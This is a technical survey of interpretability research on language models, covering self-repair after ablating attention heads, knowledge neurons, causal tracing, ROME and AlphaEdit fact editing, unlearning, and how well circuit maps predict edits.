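McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, which is the opposite of how the suppressors respond. Most of this influence must come from something other than the word "Mary" itself, because removing that word's direction from the name movers' output barely affected most of the backup heads.

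### Neurons and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model predicted the next word better without the head.

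Part of the repair comes from neurons that stop cancelling a signal. If a head adds x to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x, removing the head can also remove the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair of one late head made up for at least 10 per cent of that head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested, so deleting a fixed set of neurons wouldn't prevent the repair.

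Final normalisation also offsets part of the effect of removing a head, even if no later part changes its output. A head that helps predict the next word often writes in a direction that the stream already points along, so removing it shortens the stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head directly supplies 1 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 5 per cent. The new logit is 9 × 1.05 = 9.45, so it falls by 0.55 instead of 1.

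Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers, though elsewhere they give this figure as a share of the repair. The figure also depends on the measure. In the name task, the same 5 per cent acts on a margin of about 3.6 instead of a logit of 10, so removing a contribution of 1 would leave 2.6 × 1.05, or about 2.7, a loss of about 0.9. This may be one reason later studies that measure margins find a smaller role for normalisation.

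Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. They recommend either avoiding ablation to zero, which changes the stream's length most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

### Repair in newer models

Removing a part tests only one change, so it can't show whether a backup switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the change gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the difference between the answers. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their normal activation to the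 one they have on the opposite statement, and measured how much each later part contributed to the original answer. The results roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = b + cλ

The number λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons favour neither answer and −1 when their signal is reversed. Of 81 later parts that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope c clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they supported the answer more as the neurons' signal weakened. The researchers had chosen parts whose output weights relate to words for truth or falsehood, so this proportion isn't typical of whole models.

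Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. The suppressor in the example above fits this description, with b = 0 and c = −1. But the same equation describes the backup head, with b = 1.5 and c = −1.5, which gives 0 in the intact model and 1.5 after the removal. A straight line is therefore compatible with backups, although it rules out a sudden switch. It suggests that the copying head normally inhibits the backup, as McDougall and colleagues found for the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, each with a negative slope.

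Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with size. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John on six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to take away about 0.8 of direct contribution to the margin. They then divided the repair into three parts:

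| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Less suppression | Net backup from other heads and MLPs | Normalisation | Actual loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smaller models did slightly better after the removal, while the largest model's performance fell by about two thirds of what the removed parts had contributed. The 410M and 1B models differ only in size, but they recovered in different ways, one mostly through less suppression and the other through backup. An explanation of repair in one model may therefore not apply even to a closely related one.

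The total repair is more reliable than its division into parts. Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressing heads in each model, so any other suppressors in the larger models are counted as backup. The small net backup in the 12B model is also misleading, because the loss of margin rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when the researchers held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs. The backup heads were evidently still useful, but changes elsewhere may have offset much of their contribution.

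Storing the heads' weights at low precision, a common way to compress models, gave a similar result. In OPT, another family of models, 41 per cent of the damage reached the output in the smallest version and 98 per cent in the version with 6.7 billion parameters. If this holds for other tasks, self-repair is most misleading in the small models whose circuits researchers study most often, and a deletion that seems harmless in one of them could do significant damage in a larger model.

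### Learned function or by-product

Nobody removes heads from a model in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a way to compensate for their removal. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work without those parts.

Suppression is useful in the intact model, which gives training a simpler reason to produce suppressors than repair. McDougall and colleagues found that most attention heads in GPT-2 Small make the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 makes it less so. They suggest this as one possible reason suppressors form, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows that suppression can also help with the name task. Early in training, the models it studied did worse than chance, and a head that lowers the repeated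 name's score became strongly active only around the time they recovered. After training, replacing that head's output with its average cut the margin from 3.79 to 1.13 in the 160-million-parameter model and from 3.23 to 1.63 in the billion-parameter model.

Corrections of this kind may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it, and does so more strongly when that earlier output is larger. Removing a layer's output would then weaken the next layer's correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

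For those heads, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. If that head is missing, a later one does the job instead. As evidence, they note that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and also in the name task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the idea can't apply to every part of a model.

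*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of head 9.9 increased when researchers trained GPT-2 Small further on the name task. It suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible. The increase doesn't show whether training rewards the model for surviving damage, because more practice at copying names could produce more heads that copy names either way. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with random damage and one without, and compare how well each recovers from the loss of its name movers.

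## Rewriting or removing a fact

GPT-2 Small finds "Mary" in the prompt, but a model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" has to get "Dublin" from its weights. Companies that run language models would like to correct such facts when they go out of date, and delete private or dangerous ones, without retraining the model. This would be easiest if each fact depended on only a few neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

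Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, argued that facts do depend on very few neurons. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT is an early transformer from Google that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They collected 27,738 facts, written as triples such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), with about nine differently worded prompts for each type of fact.

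To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its normal value a, and added up the gradients of P, the probability of the right answer:

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron on most of the prompts for the same fact. Requiring this on most prompts should remove neurons that respond to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and facts of different types shared almost none.

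The researchers adjusted the cut-off for each type of fact until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the figure of about four is not itself a discovery. The effects of changing these neurons are more informative. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent of its value, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

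The zeroing result follows partly from how the method selects neurons. When only one neuron varies, the integral above equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero, so the score selects the neurons whose removal lowers the probability most. Texts from a search engine give more independent evidence. The neurons for the Dublin fact had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one calling it the country's most iconic destination.

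Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts by editing the writing vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

They also tried to erase whole types of fact by setting the writing vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For people's citizenship, perplexity rose from 28.0 to 38.3, so the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 3.6 to 2.6 per cent. The edit made BERT worse at recalling these facts but didn't erase them.

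### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to English grammar, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "those" over "that" before "horses". For "these" and "those", they found neuron 1094 in layer 9 with every noun they tested. Setting it to zero made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely too.

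The edit also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is correct English. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to which words usually occur together rather than to the grammatical rule. By their measures, grammar depended on as few neurons as facts did, and in the same layers.

These edits rarely changed BERT's answer. In the most successful case, the share of correct choices fell only from 100 to 94.8 per cent. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues on two larger models, in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Whether one accepts that depends largely on what one means by knowledge. Whatever the definition, they found that a few neurons can shift the probabilities, but the rest of the model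 usually still determines which answer is most likely.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for layers and token positions instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes with "Seattle".

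In the first run, the researchers store every vector. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they add the same noise but put back one stored vector, at one token and one layer. The effect of that vector is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one stream vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the MLPs.

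Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers process the restored vector. They restored a stream vector again, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Vectors from low layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. A vector that has passed through the middle MLP layers evidently contains something that a vector from a lower layer lacks.

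They propose that the middle MLP layers recognise the subject at the last token of its name and add stored facts about it to the stream. Attention heads in higher layers then copy these facts to the end of the prompt, much as information moves from "Dallas" to the last token in Gemma. At "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model has no access to the words that follow, so it presumably adds several properties at once.

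The division between early MLP layers and late attention appears on average, but Niu and colleagues found that it was missing for grammar and for many individual facts. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?*, points out that the traces identify a range of layers rather than a single best one, because the implementation restores ten layers at a time.

### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

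To test their account, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts in one of these layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output of an MLP layer as a matrix product, Wk. The vector k lists the activations of the layer's neurons, and the columns of W are the neurons' writing vectors. They call k a key and Wk the value stored under it. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention heads.) In this picture, a fact doesn't need its own neurons, because the key for the Eiffel Tower is a pattern across the whole layer.

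Suppose an editor wants GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The editor first runs the model on 50 short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and records the activations in the chosen layer at the last token. The average of these activations is the key, k*.

The second step is to use gradient descent to find a new value v*. When this vector replaces the layer's output at "Tower", the model should continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model continues to treat it as a tower.

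The last step is to change the weights so that the key k* gives the value v*, while the values of other keys change as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C is a sum of kkᵀ over many keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It records which combinations of neurons ordinary text uses, and how strongly. To see what the edit does to any other key k, multiply both sides by k:

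W′k = Wk + s(k) (v* − Wk*)

s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit can only add a multiple s of one fixed vector, v* − Wk*, to the layer's output, which is why its rank is one. For the Eiffel Tower, s is 1, so the output is exactly v*. For everything else, s should be close to 0.

A layer with two neurons shows why C matters. Suppose ordinary text activates the first neuron ten times as strongly as the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 1), and some unrelated subject has the key (1, 0). Then s for the unrelated subject is 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent. Without C, s would be 50 per cent. The formula puts nearly all of the change into the writing vector of the second neuron, which ordinary text activates only weakly.

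### How well the edit works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements about thousands of subjects. They counted how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both on the original wording and on paraphrases. They also counted how often the old answer kept the higher probability for similar subjects where it is still right, such as other places in Paris. The table shows the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately.

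| Method | New answer wins, same wording | New answer wins, paraphrase | Old answer wins, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than making no edit. Further training changed either too much or too little, depending on the limit placed on it, while ROME did well in all three columns. These percentages slightly overstate ROME's success, because an edit counts as successful even if the new answer is only barely more probable than the old one. On average, the new answer led by 97.9 percentage points on the original wording and by 62.7 on paraphrases.

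The edit also affected text that Meng and colleagues had not optimised it for. Their project page describes editing GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then gave directions from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and listed places in Rome when asked what was nearby. They also edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then credited Curie with the first vaccine, but described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

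Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 such edits. They picked ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as text from the model with limited further training, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### Implied facts that don't change

Changing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it, which researchers call ripple effects. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, a tourist who wants to see it has to go to Italy. According to Niu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues tested whether edited models get these implied facts right. After an edit that moves the software engineer Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should name Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Editing methods succeeded on about 90 per cent of paraphrases but only about 50 per cent of implied facts.

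*But is it really in Rome?* gives examples of edits made with ROME, mostly on GPT-2. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. When a prompt then asked about famous sights in Rome without mentioning the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when a prompt started from Paris, the model still placed the tower there. Another edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model answered English whenever the prompt contained her name, but French when the prompt referred to her through a film role.

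Niu and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 XL. They edited the model to answer that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer, but it still answered "dentist" for a person with "tooth pain". After they edited it to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

The formula predicts most of these failures. The edit has its full effect only when the layer receives the key for "Eiffel Tower". A prompt that starts with Rome or Paris produces a different key, for which s is close to 0, so the layer gives its old output. Meng and colleagues state that ROME changes a fact in one direction and that the reverse needs a second edit. The test on Ottawa is therefore a good way to check whether the model now has a consistent picture of the world, but a poor way to check whether the edit worked as designed.

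The formula doesn't explain why a question about the city where Humphrey studied should fail, because that prompt contains the name "Watts Humphrey" and so produces roughly the right key. The result depends on what v* contains. The editor optimised v* to make the model output "Harvard" on one kind of prompt. A vector can do that by raising the probability of that word directly, without representing Harvard in the form that later layers need to find its city. The swap at the last token in Gemma had this effect, producing "California" instead of "Sacramento". An editor could use the J-lens to check whether v* represents Harvard in that form.

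Some consequences of an edit have no correct answer. *But is it really in Rome?* raises the question of what should happen to "the famous tower in Paris" once the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The new location alone doesn't determine whether Paris now has another tower or none. Whoever edits the model would have to decide, because no map of the model could settle it.

### Unrelated facts that do change

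An edit can also affect subjects it wasn't meant to change. In the two-neuron example, a subject whose key is (1, 0.5) would have s = 0.51/1.01, so it would receive about half of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower. Subjects with similar keys are often related in meaning, but how much their keys overlap doesn't depend on whether the edited fact logically affects them.

*But is it really in Rome?* tested this by editing GPT-2 to say that cheese comes from something other than milk. For "cheese", the log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, making "milk" about 3,400 times less likely. It also fell for words such as "cheddar" and "gouda", but the model's answer for the French word "fromage" stayed the same. An edit to "cheddar" affected "cheese" more than it affected "cheddar" itself. According to the paper, these results vary with the prompt.

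Common benchmarks can miss an edit's effects on similar subjects. On the zsRE question set, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 per cent of unrelated questions correctly both before and after ROME edits. Meng and colleagues point out that these questions cover a huge range of subjects, most of which have nothing in common with the edited one. They therefore built their own test with similar subjects, on which the score fell from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent.

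A second kind of spillover doesn't depend on similar keys. After an edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". Obama's key probably has little in common with the Louvre's, so a more likely explanation is that the edited layer wrote an unusually strong "Rome" to the stream at "Louvre", and attention heads that retrieve locations copied it. The formula for s(k) doesn't capture this effect, because the layer gives its intended output at every token and the error arises later.

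### Repeated edits

ROME changes one fact at a time and works less well when applied repeatedly. *But is it really in Rome?* mentions in passing that the model's performance declines after about ten edits. Each edit adds s(k) times its own vector to the output for every other key k. If each edit shifts an unrelated output by 1 per cent of its length, and the directions of the shifts are unrelated to one another, the total shift after n edits is about √n per cent, or 10 per cent after 100 edits. If the shifts are all in the same direction, the total is n per cent, or 100 per cent after 100 edits.

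Even in that case, ten edits would do little damage. If the limit really is near ten, some edits must disturb other outputs by much more than 1 per cent. Later edits can also undo earlier ones. The matrix C protects keys in proportion to how often they occur in the sample of Wikipedia text, so unless the editor updates C, it gives no special protection to the facts that earlier edits changed.

Meng and colleagues developed a successor, MEMIT, which can change thousands of facts. It spreads the change over five or six layers, so each layer's weights change less, which should reduce the disturbance to other keys.

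### AlphaEdit and unused directions

ROME keeps the disturbance of other facts small, whereas AlphaEdit, a later method, is designed to keep it at zero for a chosen set of facts. The editor first collects keys for knowledge that should stay as it is, and looks for directions that none of these keys use. Let P be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector along those unused directions and removes the rest. If a proposed change to the weights is Δ, AlphaEdit applies ΔP instead:

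W′ = W + ΔP

For every preserved key k, Pk = 0, so W′k = Wk for any Δ. In the two-neuron example, suppose all preserved keys lie along the first neuron's axis. Then P keeps only the second coordinate. The edit can still give (1, 1) its new value by changing the second neuron's writing vector, and the output for (1, 0) stays exactly the same instead of changing by 1 per cent.

The guarantee covers only the preserved keys. A subject with the key (1, 0.5) would still receive half of the change. If the editor added that key to the preserved ones, the preserved keys would span both dimensions, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. A real layer has far more dimensions (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), but a large sample of text probably uses almost all of them to some degree. An editor therefore has to treat rarely used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

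The number of unused directions also limits the number of edits. If 1,000 directions count as unused, the layer can store exact new values for at most 1,000 independent keys, and beyond that it can't fit every edit exactly. AlphaEdit addresses the accumulation of damage but not ripple effects. If the preserved keys include ordinary text about Paris, the restriction even keeps the layer's output on that text unchanged, so the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris when it processes that text.

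### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their tracing results. Their edits generalised best around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified, and worked much less well at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name. If this reasoning is right, tracing a fact should help an editor choose where to change it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that assumption and found that where tracing locates a fact hardly predicts where editing it works best. This is strong evidence against the need for a map, because ROME was the best-known edit based on one. Hase and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers had missed the problem. Many of them located a behaviour and then confirmed the location by editing there. This can show that an edit works there, but they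 didn't check whether the same edit would have worked as well or better somewhere else.

The structure of the residual stream offers one explanation. Suppose several middle layers each write a little of "Paris" at the token "Tower", six units in total, and later heads copy the sum. An edit that subtracts six units of "Paris" and adds six of "Rome" gives those heads the same input whether it is made in layer 10 or layer 18. The edit has to outweigh the total, regardless of which layer contributed most. Gradient descent makes this easier still, because it can fit a different v* to each layer.

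If this explanation is right, an edit should work over a wide range of layers, but only until the heads have copied the information to other tokens. *But is it really in Rome?* notes, citing Meng and colleagues' results, that edits in early layers still generalise but edits in late layers don't. Swapping "Texas" at the city token in Gemma also worked only before the information was copied. The exact layer may therefore matter much less than choosing the right token and editing it before the copying happens.

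A trace shows where information is present during a run, but a researcher editing weights would also need to know which weights put it there. When a stream vector is restored in layer 15, the answer may recover because the vector carries information that layer 15 did nothing to produce. Even knowing which weights produced the information wouldn't be enough to find the best place for an edit if an edit in another layer can override the original storage.

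It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with the match that Meng and colleagues reported between tracing and editing. They compared average curves, and both methods may favour the middle layers on average even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't predict the best layer for editing it. In that case, using one middle layer for every edit would work about as well as tracing each fact first.

Niu and colleagues agree that the traces are unreliable guides, but they reject the more general conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They think the mistake is to look only at MLP layers. ROME edits only the MLP weights, even though the account it relies on has attention heads copying the fact to the output. They argue that reliable editing will require the whole circuit, although they concede that methods for finding circuits are at an early stage. Their tests show that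 ROME's edits are shallow, so a better method may be possible, but they didn't build one that uses the circuit.

### Why removal is harder than rewriting

ROME can rewrite a fact without removing the old one. Suppose "Paris" scores four points higher than any other city after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and six neurons each add one point to its score. An editor can change the answer by adding eight points to "Rome", which leaves all six neurons as they were. Making the model answer wrongly without inserting a new answer would require switching off at least five of those neurons, and more if other parts of the model compensate.

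Shone and Dunlap found something similar when they switched off neurons in open models. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The models recalled facts along several paths, and the neurons on these paths generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results count against the idea that one fact sits in about four neurons, but they also mean that a person can read the paths, even though there are many.

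If the model also uses the related concepts for other facts, as it does with the neuron for "John", there may be no set of neurons that an editor can switch off to delete only one fact. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* describes a more precise method, PISCES, which splits the vectors of MLP layers into interpretable features, finds the ones that belong to the unwanted concept and removes only those from the weights. If a neuron's writing vector were 3a + 2b, with a for the unwanted concept and b for something else, PISCES would leave 2b, while zeroing the neuron would remove both.

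*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method reduced accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7 per cent in tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The method was only modestly better than the leading alternatives on that measure, but it was up to 31 per cent better at preserving other knowledge, and its removals were up to 38 per cent more robust. A partial map therefore seems to have helped much more with limiting side effects and making the edit last than with the immediate effect. Tests that measure only whether the model stops giving the answer would miss most of that benefit.

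Some of the information may also lie outside the MLP layers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that erasure often fails partly because most methods ignore the embeddings, and proposes a method that edits them too. This is plausible, because unedited layers can still read a token's embedding from the stream.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Most attempts to remove knowledge use further training instead of editing chosen neurons or features. In this approach, called unlearning, developers train the model to do badly on a set of texts about an unwanted subject and hope that it keeps its other abilities. They usually judge the result by the model's score on questions about the subject.

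In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared neurons before and after the training to see how each family of methods had lowered the score and whether the facts were still there. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Training rewards the model for giving worse answers on the chosen texts, whether it loses the facts or only stops using them when the subject comes up. If facts are spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes, losing them would require many changes and would probably damage other abilities, which the training penalises. A smaller change that affects only the output would meet the same target with less damage.

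The finding covers one subject and a particular set of published models, so it doesn't show that unlearning can never remove a fact. But it does show that a model with a low score may still have dangerous knowledge, just as a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still store the fact that it is in Paris. Checking either model requires looking for the old fact along other routes, which is easier with a map of the neurons that carry it.

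## How well a map of a circuit predicts the effect of an edit

Causal tracing turned out to be a poor guide to the best layer for editing a fact, but it identifies only a range of layers. A circuit is a more detailed map, so one might expect edits to its parts to change only the behaviour it describes.

How well a map of a circuit predicts the effect of an edit depends on whether the circuit is faithful, consistent and specific. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the model ablated, as about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B did for the choice between "has" and "have". It is consistent if similar prompts use mostly the same parts, so that a map drawn from some prompts applies to others. It is specific if removing it harms its own task much more than other tasks. Even a faithful and consistent circuit is a bad target for an edit if it isn't specific, because removing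 it also harms other tasks.

### Testing circuits on six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency and specificity in five open models with up to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without training as an assistant, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

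They drew a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Each example came with an altered version that has a different answer, such as a sum with other numbers. The score of a part was

score = (difference in its activation between the two versions) × (gradient)

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes with that activation. They calculated it both with EAP-IG, which averages it over five points between the two versions, and with relevance patching (RelP), which takes it from a simplified copy of the model, much as Arora and colleagues did for the Dallas question. The 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores form the example's circuit, and the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits form the task's circuit.

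Consistency and specificity then become two numbers:

reuse = (parts in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit) / (parts in the example's circuit)

specificity gap = (accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit)

If an example's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them belong to the task's circuit, reuse is 87.5 per cent. If removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 90 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by an average of 30, the gap is 60 points. Li and Subramani also removed random parts of the same number and kind to find out how much damage any removal of that size would do.

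The whole experiment had two versions, one using components (whole attention heads and whole MLP layers) and the other using single neurons.

| Parts and scoring method | Reuse (median) | Damage beyond random removal, as share of intact accuracy | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
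| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were fairly specific but shared few neurons from one example to the next. The researchers found the same pattern when they set the removed parts to average values instead of zero.

### Why whole components aren't specific

The size of the component circuits explains much of their poor specificity. Under EAP-IG, the circuits in Gemma 2 2B have about 24 parts, 93.5 per cent of them MLP layers. Removing such a circuit removes about 22 of the model's 26 MLP layers, which would ruin performance on almost any task. It also leaves only about four MLP layers for the random comparison, so the random set can't contain the same mix of parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit for a typical addition example contains all 28 MLP layers.

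Li and Subramani also tested the parts that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. Removing these parts usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they came from. The exception was addition, where removing them cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by an average of 25 per cent on the other tasks.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the start of the text, like the idle heads that use the first token as an attention sink. Another attends to whatever matters in the prompt, giving 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent to the names in sentences about people. A head like this is useful in each task, so it belongs on every map, but removing it to stop the model from adding would also affect how the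 model handles names.

The circuit found for a task depended heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, the component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. This was lower than the overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. An editor could therefore choose quite different targets depending on which method they used.

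### Why the neurons keep changing

The low reuse among neurons may be partly due to the length of the lists. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so a list of 10 per cent has at least 22,900 per example. If a task needs only a few hundred, as the verb test suggests, most of the others matter very little, and which of them make the list would depend on small differences between prompts. Even the smallest circuits that Li and Subramani tested, at 1 per cent, had more than 2,000 neurons per example.

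In the name task, removing the recurring neurons didn't lower accuracy. Removing the circuit's 256 recurring sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B didn't lower it either. But removing the top features of each individual example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A map that keeps only recurring components would miss the part of the computation that someone editing the model probably wants to change.

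Features were otherwise not much better than neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and specificity was nearly the same. The feature circuits had only about a tenth as many parts, but this is largely because the method took 10 per cent of a much shorter list.

Removing a circuit specific to one task can still impair other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own neurons were removed, and the multiple-choice tasks lost 55 to 72 per cent of theirs. But each of these tasks also lost between 26 and 31 per cent when another task's neurons were removed. These circuits contain about 2,200 neurons on average, so the figures are of little use for predicting what changing one neuron would do.

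Li and Subramani conclude that controlling a model through its circuits is not precise. Their results support this for deleting whole heads and layers, but apply less to an edit like replacing "Texas" with "California", which changes the residual stream along particular directions and leaves every part of the model running. Li and Subramani make the same reservation about steering.

### Two features for "green"

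People who steer a model want to know in advance which of several similar features will change its answer. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, gives an example with the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features in the model's middle layers are active at the same token, respond to text about green, and directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

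The two features differ in effect because they feed into different later features, not because of their triggers or the words they promote. The one that seemed to have no effect feeds into features for colour codes in programming, such as the digits in "#6dbe5b". The effective one feeds into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". These connections also led to a correct prediction about the seemingly useless feature. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

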